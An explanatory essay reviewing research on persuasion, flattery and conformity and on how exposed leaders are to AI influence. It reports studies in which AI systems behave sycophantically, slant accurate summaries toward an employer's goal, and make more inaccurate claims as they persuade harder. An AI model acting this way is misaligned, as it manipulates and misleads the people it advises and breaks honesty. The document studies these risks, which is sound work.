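# Human susceptibility to persuasion, flattery and conformity, and how exposed leaders are to AI influence

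## What influence, manipulation and exposure mean

Social influence is the change people cause in one another's beliefs, attitudes and choices. Much of the research on it examines why people change their judgments for reasons other than the merits, such as a compliment that came with the advice or the agreement of everyone else in the room. Some leaders now consult AI systems directly, and others read papers that staff wrote with AI help. A leader here is a person whose decisions bind or strongly affect many others, such as a minister, legislator, senior official, chief executive or commander. Most experiments on AI influence have tested ordinary volunteers, so it is unclear how far their results apply to leaders.

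### The basic terms

Influence, the widest term, covers any change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or choices that another person or a system causes. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on language models (the systems behind chatbots), Jones and Bergen (2024) treat persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking and that the person can in principle resist. Coercion is also influence, but it changes the person's options, as when a threat makes the consequences of refusing worse.

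Rational persuasion gives people relevant reasons and evidence that they can assess. Manipulative persuasion bypasses their judgment or exploits its weaknesses, and it can do this with true statements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two by awareness: manipulated people are not fully aware of the influence or do not fully understand it, while rationally persuaded people authentically endorse their new beliefs.

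The target's awareness is a poor test of manipulation on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people commonly count nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulation, although the target usually knows exactly what is going on. Calling every non-rational influence manipulation is too broad, since it would include dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which leaves out nagging, and some as pressure, which leaves out deceit. Others have given up on defining it. The definition above is closest to Joel Rudinow's 1978 account, in which the manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness. People can still argue about what counts as a weakness, but the definition covers both deceit and nagging. It also does not depend on intent, which makes it useful for AI, because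 researchers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions.

Attempts at manipulation do not always succeed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both the attempts and their effects in experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants discussed policy, money or health with a Google model, while a control group did not talk to it. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely people were to change their beliefs or behaviour, so counting tactics in a transcript is not a reliable way to measure their effect.

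Flattery is praise meant to please its target, often exaggerated. Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, compare it to a bribe in words, but a bribe is usually an open deal, while flattery normally works only if the target takes it for an honest compliment. Praise can also be flattery without being exaggerated. They note that listing a woman's degrees and awards is proper when introducing her public lecture but is flattery at a private dinner. Ingratiation is the broader term for behaviour that aims to win someone's liking. Its main forms are flattery and feigned agreement, which means overstating how much one shares a person's views.

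Conformity is a change in one's own answer or view towards that of a group. A subordinate who feigns agreement, but whose real view has not changed, has not conformed. A minister who drops an objection on finding that eight colleagues disagree has conformed, whether or not any of them pressed her to. She is sometimes right to do so, because the agreement of eight people who checked the figures separately is good evidence, though it is hardly better than one person's view if the others copied the first. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, describes operators faking a group by posting in bulk to make an opinion look popular. This can change minds because people tend to conform to the views around them.

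Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user beyond what the facts support. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) traces the idea to research on flattery and feigned agreement, but warns that AI systems lack a human flatterer's social position and conscious goals. The definition therefore has to rest on what the system does. Agreement alone does not make a reply sycophantic, and a sycophantic reply can even contradict the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you".

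*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test for sycophancy with three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering self-description, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the response a worse guide to the truth. Suppose a minister writes that a reform will pay for itself and asks for a summary of the costs. If the system leaves out a doubt that it would otherwise have listed, all three conditions hold. If the minister supplies new figures and the system revises its estimate to fit them, the third condition fails, and the revision is ordinary updating. Agreement with a false claim can also be a simple mistake. To rule that out, the experiments in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) use only questions that the model answers correctly under neutral wording.

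### Three cases

**An adviser tells a minister only true things, and chooses them to mislead.** Say the minister must decide whether to extend a railway. The adviser reports that passengers like the new trains and that two of the three contractors kept to budget, and does not mention that the third overspent by more than the whole project was meant to save. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call the active use of true statements to create a false impression "paltering". It differs from a lie of commission, which uses a false statement, and from a lie of omission, in which the deceiver merely stays silent. In their experiments palterers thought about the truth of their words, while targets thought about having been misled and, once they found out, judged the tactic about as harshly as lying. (Questions about data in other papers by one of the authors, Francesca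 Gino, led her co-authors to disclose who had handled the data in their joint work. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the four say that she took part in data collection only for the second pilot study, and the fourth does not know.)

This is manipulation, though the border is less clear than the example suggests. Every brief leaves things out, and Jones and Bergen note that there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion when facts are used selectively. Some selection is unavoidable, but that does not excuse choosing facts in order to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another but a man still may not shove his rival out of the door. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public discourse, offers a better test. It defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation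 a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant. By that measure, a hurried, honest adviser can mislead a minister as badly as a scheming one and lead to an equally wrong railway decision, though few people would call the honest adviser a manipulator.

If a general has planned an operation well and a colonel who wants promotion tells him so, Eylon and Heyd would call this flattery even though the compliment is true. The colonel would not have given the compliment without something to gain, and might just as well have praised a bad plan, so the general learns nothing about his plan from it.

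Researchers who study AI praise count differently. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, estimate how much praise a response contains and how much the situation warrants, given the quality of the contribution and the ability one would expect of the person. The sycophantic part is the excess, with a floor of zero:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

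The score is zero if a plan warrants 0.7 and receives 0.6, and 0.7 if it warrants 0.2 and receives 0.9. Expectations matter because praise that suits a child who has added 5 and 5 would be absurd for a mathematics professor. Deserved praise is never sycophantic on this measure, though it can be flattery when a person gives it. Eylon and Heyd's worry still applies to AI in one respect. A system that praises every plan will sometimes be right, but even then its praise is worthless because it does not vary with the plan's quality.

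**When an AI system changes a leader's mind with accurate evidence**, this is rational persuasion if the evidence is relevant, fairly chosen and open to the leader's assessment, however far the leader moves. A finance minister who abandons a bad tax after reading good data has not been manipulated. The size of a change in opinion therefore cannot show that the influence was improper. Judging AI influence by its quality is difficult, and DeliberationBench is a benchmark for doing so.

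Advice can be accurate and still slanted, as the railway adviser illustrates. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 AI model configurations the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, in each of 160 invented scenarios. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one in the role of an institution's employee, with a goal such as raising enrolment but no instructions on how to pursue it. The models kept nearly all the facts in both versions. In the employee version, they mainly moved favourable facts forward and changed the wording, so that a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". On a framing score that gives each mention of a fact +1 if it favours the goal and −1 if it disfavours it, the average rose by between 0.15 and 0.30, depending on the model. The study measured texts and did not test whether readers decided differently. Still,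 an AI summary can be accurate and complete and lean towards the goals of whoever wrote its instructions, and a leader who checks only the facts will not notice.

### Susceptibility and exposure

Susceptibility is how much a given attempt at influence changes a person's judgment once it reaches them. Exposure combines susceptibility with how often influence reaches the person, how much depends on their decisions and how weak the checks on them are.

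A person who is harder to sway can still be swayed more often if she faces more attempts. Suppose a shopkeeper changes a decision in 10 of every 100 attempts to sway her, and a defence minister in 1 of every 100. If the shopkeeper faces 5 attempts a year and the minister 500, the shopkeeper would change one decision every two years and the minister five a year. Even if the ministry's reviewers caught four of those five, one changed decision a year would still get through. That is twice the shopkeeper's rate, and the minister's decision would bind a whole country.

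These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all attempts as equal and independent when real attempts are neither, but it shows why the number of attempts matters. Jones and Bergen observe that AI systems produce persuasive text so quickly and cheaply that people may see far more of it, whatever its quality. They also cite research suggesting that mere exposure to an argument can make it more believable.

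Leaders also attract attempts to influence them. Eylon and Heyd write that people with status and power naturally attract flattery and often grow suspicious of praise as a result. Most people still believe they can tell flattery from sincere praise, so flattery always has some chance of working. Eylon and Heyd give an example from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, in which the conspirator Decius tells Caesar that Caesar hates flatterers, and Caesar, most flattered, agrees.

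### How researchers measure an effect

The simplest measure is points on a 0-to-100 attitude scale. If people who talk to an AI system move from 40 to 52 on average, and a control group moves from 40 to 44, the effect is 8 points. The meaning of that effect depends on what the control group did. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that also leaned to one side, so the effect is what the conversation added beyond the effect of one-sided reading.

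Comparing studies that use different scales requires a common unit, usually a standardised effect size such as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for small samples. An 8-point difference gives a g of about 0.4 if the standard deviation is 20, and about 0.2 if it is 40. Both the point difference and g are based on averages, so an 8-point difference could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved by 80 points. Research on advice also uses the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

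### The argument that leaders are exposed

The argument has five premises, and some matter more than others. It would fail if AI never reached leaders while they were making decisions. But leaders could still be exposed in the way the defence minister is even if they were somewhat harder to influence than other people.

1. **Argument, flattery and group agreement can move people in general.** Controlled experiments in which judgments barely moved would count against this, as would effects that vanished within days. If people moved only when the arguments were good, the premise would survive but most of the worry would go.

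2. **Ability, experience and office do not protect leaders.** The most direct evidence comes from a paired experiment, which runs the same test on leaders and on ordinary citizens and compares the two effects. A much smaller effect among leaders would count against the premise. Leaders' own confidence that they can spot flattery would not, since most people share it.

3. **AI systems can supply these influences at least as well as people.** Trials in which human persuaders, flatterers or groups moved people further than AI did would count against this. Jones and Bergen add two reasons why AI might change little: it may not improve on the best messages that humans already write, and messages for opposing sides may cancel out. The second is less reassuring for a leader who relies on a single assistant and hears only its version.

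4. **AI reaches leaders when they decide.** Usage logs, surveys or interviews could count against this if they showed that leaders and their staff keep AI away from decisions, or use it only for chores such as translation. A leader who never opens a chatbot is weak evidence, because the person who drafts the leader's briefs may use one all day.

5. **Existing checks would often miss it.** Trials in which reviewers, fact-checkers or rival advisers reliably caught slanted or sycophantic AI advice would count against this. For two particular checks there is already some evidence in the premise's favour. Fact-checkers would find little to correct in the slant that Giannouris and colleagues measured, because it lay mostly in order and wording. Labels may not help much either: when Cheng and colleagues told some of 801 participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that it came from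 a person, they found no significant difference in how far sycophantic replies swayed them. Those participants were members of the public imagining themselves in personal disputes, however, and they had no officials to read the reply first.

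## How far arguments change minds, from people and from AI

How much an argument changes people's minds depends partly on how much they think about it. The best-known theory of this is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" is their term for thinking a message through, such as by checking its claims against what one already knows and looking for objections.

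The model describes two routes to a changed mind. People on the central route weigh the arguments themselves, while people on the peripheral route rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or popularity. People take the central route when they have both the motivation and the ability to think the message through. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, name personal relevance, prior knowledge and complexity as influences on which route people take. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, add distractions and whether the person expects to have to respond. If motivation or ability is low, people rely more on cues. The model predicts that the central route produces larger and longer-lasting changes of mind.

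Suppose an energy minister receives a forty-page paper arguing for a new reactor. She has followed the subject for ten years and must defend the decision in parliament, so she reads the paper closely and sends back questions. At eleven that night she gets an equally long paper on fishing quotas, which she knows little about. She checks who signed it and approves it. Leaders are usually motivated to take the central route because their decisions matter, but they often lack the time or knowledge.

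Careful thought can make people harder to persuade. People often argue back when evidence contradicts a strongly held belief, as Argyle and colleagues note, and this can weaken or even reverse the evidence's effect. People also tend to look harder at a message once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. An answer from a chatbot that a minister chose to consult may not arouse that suspicion.

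### Why campaigns move so few people

Much of the evidence on persuasion outside the laboratory comes from election campaigns, and most of it shows small effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found minimal persuasive effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested political advertisements in 59 randomised experiments and found small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience.

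A campaign can fail because people never take in its message or because they reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate these two steps, which the political scientist John Zaller called receiving and accepting. In a survey experiment, nearly everyone receives the message because researchers pay participants to watch or read it. In one experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a three-minute video of a teacher raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of such an effect would survive if a video ran as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%.

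Long conversations are an exception to the pattern of small effects. In earlier field experiments, they allowed canvassers to make lasting changes to voters' political attitudes. Such conversations used to be rare because each one needed a trained person, but chatbots can now hold millions at once.

### What happens when AI makes the argument

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest tests in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments, tens of thousands of British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

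The average AI set-up moved people 9.4 points further than the control. Conversations moved people more than a single 200-word message from the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

The researchers then looked for what made some systems more persuasive than others. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training added about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves, mattered more and raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The team also built a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that one. With this method, a small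 open model that anyone can download was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent people with modest resources from using persuasive AI.

The instructions given to the model, or prompt, affected its persuasiveness by up to 27%. The best prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence, and it moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a prompt that simply asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the simple prompt, including moral reframing, which ties a position to values the listener already holds.

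Personalisation added only 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5. The team gave models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also trained them on details such as age and political party. This is evidence against the popular fear that AI will sway people mainly by exploiting what it knows about them.

AI claims became less accurate as persuasion rose. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate overall. When they told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system with every advantage at once would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start, but that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

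Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people any better. More likely, a model pushed to produce more factual claims runs short of accurate ones. Listeners still end up more convinced and less well informed.

People's views on policy may be easier to change than their votes, because most people have thought less about policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether talking with AI could change people's choice of candidate. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe the main experiment, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to stay respectful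 and factual and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. Lin and Czarnek's team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

Likely Trump voters who talked to the model supporting Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is less than half the average effect on policy views in the British experiments, but the choice was between two of the most familiar people in the country. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, although all had instructions to be truthful. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but it still shifted their views.

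### Are AI systems better persuaders than people?

These experiments show that AI can persuade people, but not that it does so better than a person would. Early comparisons suggested that the two were about equally persuasive. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an overall difference of g = 0.02, which is less than half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, with AI more persuasive in some and people more persuasive in others.

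By contrast, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI shifted people's views more than every group of human persuaders did. Persuaders and members of the public exchanged typed messages on ten British policy proposals, and the public did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. AI was more persuasive even though the debaters chose the proposals, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

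| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It narrowed the gap a little, though the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance. No single persuader clearly outperformed AI.

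AI was also more persuasive than people when real money was at stake. In one experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence, while AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Part of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the AI models used. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies until May 2025, and the ones they included used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later experiments used models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best evidence that this matters is in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which repeated an older comparison with newer models. In the 2025 experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, chatbots were about as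 persuasive as campaign videos. With the newer models, chatbots raised support for the immigrant tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video.

The studies also differed in format. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message, which gives AI no chance to answer objections or add new points. In the expert study, every contest was a conversation, and the median length was 14 minutes.

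The studies also compared AI with different kinds of human persuasion. The two experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, which supplied almost half of the participants in the meta-analysis, compared chatbots with professionally made videos. The expert study compared AI with people typing to strangers. Typing is a poor medium for a skilled talker, and the rules made it harder by preventing human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or starting a reply while waiting for their partner. They averaged one 54-word message every 95 seconds, while AI replied with 294 words in under a second.

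That difference in speed seems to explain most of AI's lead. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The two results are therefore fairly consistent. AI can put far more argument into a conversation than the best human persuaders can, but it has no special skill at arguing that they lack. These experiments did not test how AI compares with an official who has a week to write a minister's brief, and who faces less time pressure than a debater in a chat window. The official may also have the minister's trust, which none of these persuaders had from the people they met.

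### Why facts in bulk persuade

Slowing the AI down also cut the number of checkable claims it made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found the same pattern a year earlier, in which each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Neither result proves that the claims themselves persuaded people. Slower, shorter messages differ from fast, long ones in several ways, and the link with the number of claims is a correlation across groups. But some rival explanations fit the evidence less well. Participants who talked to the slowed AI gave it lower ratings, most of all for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, while their ratings of its warmth fell about half as much. The number of claims also predicted persuasion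 better than the number of words did.

If the content of an argument matters most, changing how it is delivered should make little difference. Argyle and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 in two experiments on about 3,700 Americans, one about immigration and one about teaching in schools. Some people read a general message. Others read a message tailored to their characteristics and beliefs, argued with the AI over six turns, or had a six-turn "motivational interview" in which it drew out their own reasons to change. The elaboration likelihood model suggests the conversations should have worked best, because they made people engage with the subject.

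The messages and conversations generally moved people by between 2.5 and 4 points, and neither customising the message nor turning it into a conversation clearly helped. The interview, in which the AI offered no new information or arguments, was often the weakest of the four. These results seem to conflict with the British finding that conversation beats a single message. But Argyle and colleagues' conversations were short, and they confirmed that their messages and conversations made largely the same arguments. Conversation may help mainly because it leaves room for more facts.

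The persuader's identity seems to matter little as well, although expertise is a standard example of a peripheral cue. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that an AI system could still talk people out of conspiracy theories when it was presented as a human expert. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that a chatbot had the same effect whether participants were told it was a person or an AI system. Labels had not reduced the effect of sycophantic replies either.

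(The conspiracy research has a problem in its background. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had reported in 2024 that conversations with AI durably reduce conspiracy beliefs. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the journal *Science* is reviewing that paper because of inconsistent screening of participants and errors in its public data. The team says that its corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.)

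Some evidence also goes against the emphasis on facts. Chen, Kalla and Le found no overall benefit from the fact-based prompt that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used. The prompt seemed to make Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Telling a model to use facts evidently doesn't ensure that it uses them well, and models may already supply plenty without being told.

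Even if large numbers of facts do persuade people, it is unclear how. Each claim might add a little weight, as evidence should. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, in which case the list would work as a peripheral cue even though it looks like reasoning. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

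It matters which of the three is right, because only the first two look much like rational persuasion. One finding suggests the third, or at least that people don't check what they hear. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. People who cannot tell true claims from false ones are not really assessing evidence, even when it moves them. The first premise of the case that leaders are exposed, that arguments change minds, therefore survives. So does most of the worry behind it, since the arguments do not have to be good.

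A minister would catch some errors that an online volunteer misses, at least on subjects she knows. But anyone would struggle to check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and an expert who spots two mistakes may still be influenced by the other 35.

### When is this influence beneficial?

A large shift in opinion can be an improvement, so judging AI's influence requires a standard that doesn't depend on already agreeing about the right answer. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose using deliberative polls as that standard. These polls measure the opinions of a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree. If AI shifts opinions in the same directions, that is some evidence that its influence is healthy.

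Researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals, on subjects including taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbot design, with six leading AI models. They told the models to act as discussion partners, not persuaders, and compared the results with four earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions tended to move in the same directions as they had in the polls, while a control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

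Deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but conversations with AI did not. People's opinions ended up slightly more spread out, though the increase was not clearly larger than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, since a chatbot that agrees with both sides gives neither a reason to move, but they did not test this.

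The match with deliberative polls is encouraging, but it concerns averages across many questions, so it doesn't show that a particular person heard good reasons on a particular question. Two processes can also move opinion in the same direction for different reasons. And the polls are an imperfect standard, because someone has to choose the experts and write the balanced material.

The result also depends heavily on the AI's goal. In the persuasion experiments, researchers assigned the position, and models successfully argued for positions on both the left and the right. On two questions, Chen, Kalla and Le had models argue against whatever each participant believed, so the models argued both sides. A technique that can move people towards either answer can work whether or not that answer is correct. The same model might therefore be a good influence on a minister who asks it to discuss a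 tax, but a bad one if it has hidden instructions to promote that tax.

### From an average voter to one leader

For anyone who wants to change an election, the expensive part is getting people to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for video advertisements. They paid between $2.39 and $3.68 for each conversation, including the cost of finding participants, and assumed that each one produced a lasting shift of 5 percentage points:

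cost per persuaded voter = cost per conversation ÷ share of people persuaded = $3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

This comparison favors AI much more than it appears to. The researchers assumed that advertisements would have only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, the lowest expert estimate, but that chatbots would keep all of theirs. If advertisements kept 14%, the median estimate, the same calculation would put their cost at about $7 per voter. The figures do not show that AI is a cheaper way to win votes, and the researchers doubted that enough people would agree to talk to a political chatbot.

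Leaders differ from ordinary voters as targets of persuasion. A minister who asks an AI system for advice every day already gives it the attention that campaigns struggle to get. Experts discount the effect of advertisements, which people only half-watch, but that discount may be much too large for her. The experiments involved long, attentive conversations, so they may be closer to her situation than to an ordinary voter's.

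The average shift is a poor guide to how any one leader would respond, but the expert study also measured how often people switched sides. Among participants who started out opposed to the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. Many of those who switched may have held their original opinion only loosely. A minister who has defended a policy in public for years has much more to lose by abandoning it.

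The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about voters, who may hear an argument months before they vote, but less so about leaders, who often decide soon after getting advice. In the donation experiment, the effect on a new request had disappeared within five months, but the charity kept the money from the first one. Similarly, a minister who signs a contract the same day she reads a brief would still be bound by it if she changed her mind months later.

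Repeated conversations could also keep an effect from fading. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by *s* points and that a share *r* of the total shift survives until the next one. If this continues for long enough, the shift just after each conversation settles at:

long-run shift = *s* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If one conversation shifts a person's views by 10 points and 40% of the shift survives each month, roughly as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, monthly conversations would eventually add up to a shift of about 17 points. At the same rate of fading, about 80% survives after a week, so weekly conversations would add up to 50 points. That is hard to believe, because it assumes the twentieth conversation works as well as the first. By then the AI may have no new arguments and the listener may have lost patience. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues expect people to grow more persuadable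 as they come to trust a chatbot. None of these studies measured how months of conversations with one assistant on one subject affect a person's views.

The weak results for personalisation come from the same kind of brief encounter, and show that knowing a stranger's age, party and opinions adds little to a good general argument. An assistant that has read a minister's correspondence for a year has far more information, including which colleagues she trusts and which failures she fears repeating. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that customised messages might work better if they used hard-to-obtain facts about a person, and people close to a leader are the most likely to have such facts.

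Other differences should make leaders harder to persuade. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and a minister often knows her own subject well. Her decisions have consequences for her, so she has more reason to be careful than a volunteer paid £12 an hour to discuss policy. The volunteers also heard only one side before giving their answer, whereas a minister who reads a persuasive case will often then have to meet someone who disagrees with it.

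## Flattery and what it does to chief executives

People around a leader often have good reasons to hide their disagreement. Someone who hopes for a promotion or a board seat gains little by telling a chief executive that her strategy is failing, and may gain a lot by praising it. Psychologists have studied ingratiation since Edward Jones published a book on it in 1964, but most have focused on how it helps the flatterer. A smaller body of research, mainly on American companies, examines how it affects the leader.

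### Why flattery works

According to Jones, flattery works partly because people find it hard to dislike someone who seems to admire them. Feigned agreement has a similar effect, because people tend to like those who share their opinions and because agreement indirectly compliments their judgment.

A compliment is also a small favour, and people feel some obligation to return favours. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) cites earlier surveys in which managers and directors who ingratiated themselves with a chief executive were more likely to get that executive's recommendation for a board seat at another company.

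People also examine a message less critically when it reflects well on them, and they search their memories for evidence that it is true. An executive who hears that she has excellent strategic judgment may think of two acquisitions that went well and forget the one that failed. The compliment then seems better supported than when she first heard it, although she supplied all the evidence herself. She is likely to be even less critical if the compliment comes from a fellow executive, whose expertise is one of the cues in the elaboration likelihood model, or if she has heard the same thing from others.

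Bystanders notice flattery more readily than its target does. Roos Vonk explains in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that observers suspect an ulterior motive because they can see that the flatterer depends on the other person. The target is less suspicious, and even the flatterer may not realize what he is doing. Jones thought that neither has much reason to look closely at the exchange, because both enjoy it.

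*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined 69 studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on ratings of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much people liked the ingratiator. The effects varied with the tactic, how obvious it was, and whether the person judging was the target or a bystander. Bosses can evidently like a flatterer without thinking much better of the flatterer's work. These studies measured opinions of the flatterer, but flattery may do more damage by changing leaders' opinions of themselves.

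### Flattery that people see through

Flattery may sway people even when they recognise it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this in three experiments, summarised by their university (HKUST, 2010). Participants read a leaflet in which a department store praised their fashion sense. The store could not have known how they dressed and was obviously trying to sell to them. Some had five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, while others had no time limit. The hurried group gave much more favourable answers, even about the store's sincerity.

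Chan and Sengupta conclude that flattery produces an immediate good feeling, which people correct for if they have time to think, but that the correction doesn't remove the feeling. In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for a store that had flattered them and one for a store that had not. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back to choose three days later. The researchers explain this by suggesting that the good feeling had lasted, while the participants' reasons for discounting the praise had become harder to recall.

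In the third experiment, participants learned that the store had high prices and a limited range. Their considered opinions of it fell, but their immediate reactions stayed as favourable as before. Flattery had less effect on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities.

The stakes in these experiments were small, and at least one had few participants (55 students, according to HKUST). The delay is still worrying for leaders, because a chief executive might dismiss a compliment over lunch and yet favour the person who gave it when she fills a post the following week. The writing exercise suggests that people who already feel good about themselves have less need for flattery. Chief executives tend to rate themselves highly, but the study by Park, Westphal and Stern suggests that flattery still affects them.

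### What happened to 451 chief executives

In January 2001 the researchers sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 randomly chosen American public companies, each with more than $100 million in sales. Of these, 572 replied and 451 remained in the final sample. The researchers also surveyed the outside directors and senior managers these executives dealt with, at their own companies and at others, and 3,135 of them answered.

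The survey asked these colleagues how often they had flattered the chief executive in the previous 12 months. On average, each reported giving 3.64 compliments that slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue, and agreeing 3.31 times with a strategic opinion they did not completely share. The researchers had written to 7,683 colleagues, about 13 for each chief executive who replied. If the colleagues who did not answer flattered as often as those who did, a typical chief executive received almost 50 exaggerated compliments on strategic insight a year, or about one a week.

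Much of this flattery was subtle. One manager recalled telling a chief executive that he had done a nice job of leading his company through a rough patch. The manager said he hadn't mentioned that industry conditions had been improving at the same time and might have been the main reason for the recovery. This resembles the paltering of the adviser who said only true things about the railway.

The researchers expected a chain of effects. Executives with high status would attract more flattery, which would make them overconfident, and overconfident executives would stick with a failing strategy. They measured each step as follows:

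- **Status** combined board seats at companies and non-profits, elite education, the stock ratings of the companies where the executive was an outside director, and membership of exclusive clubs.
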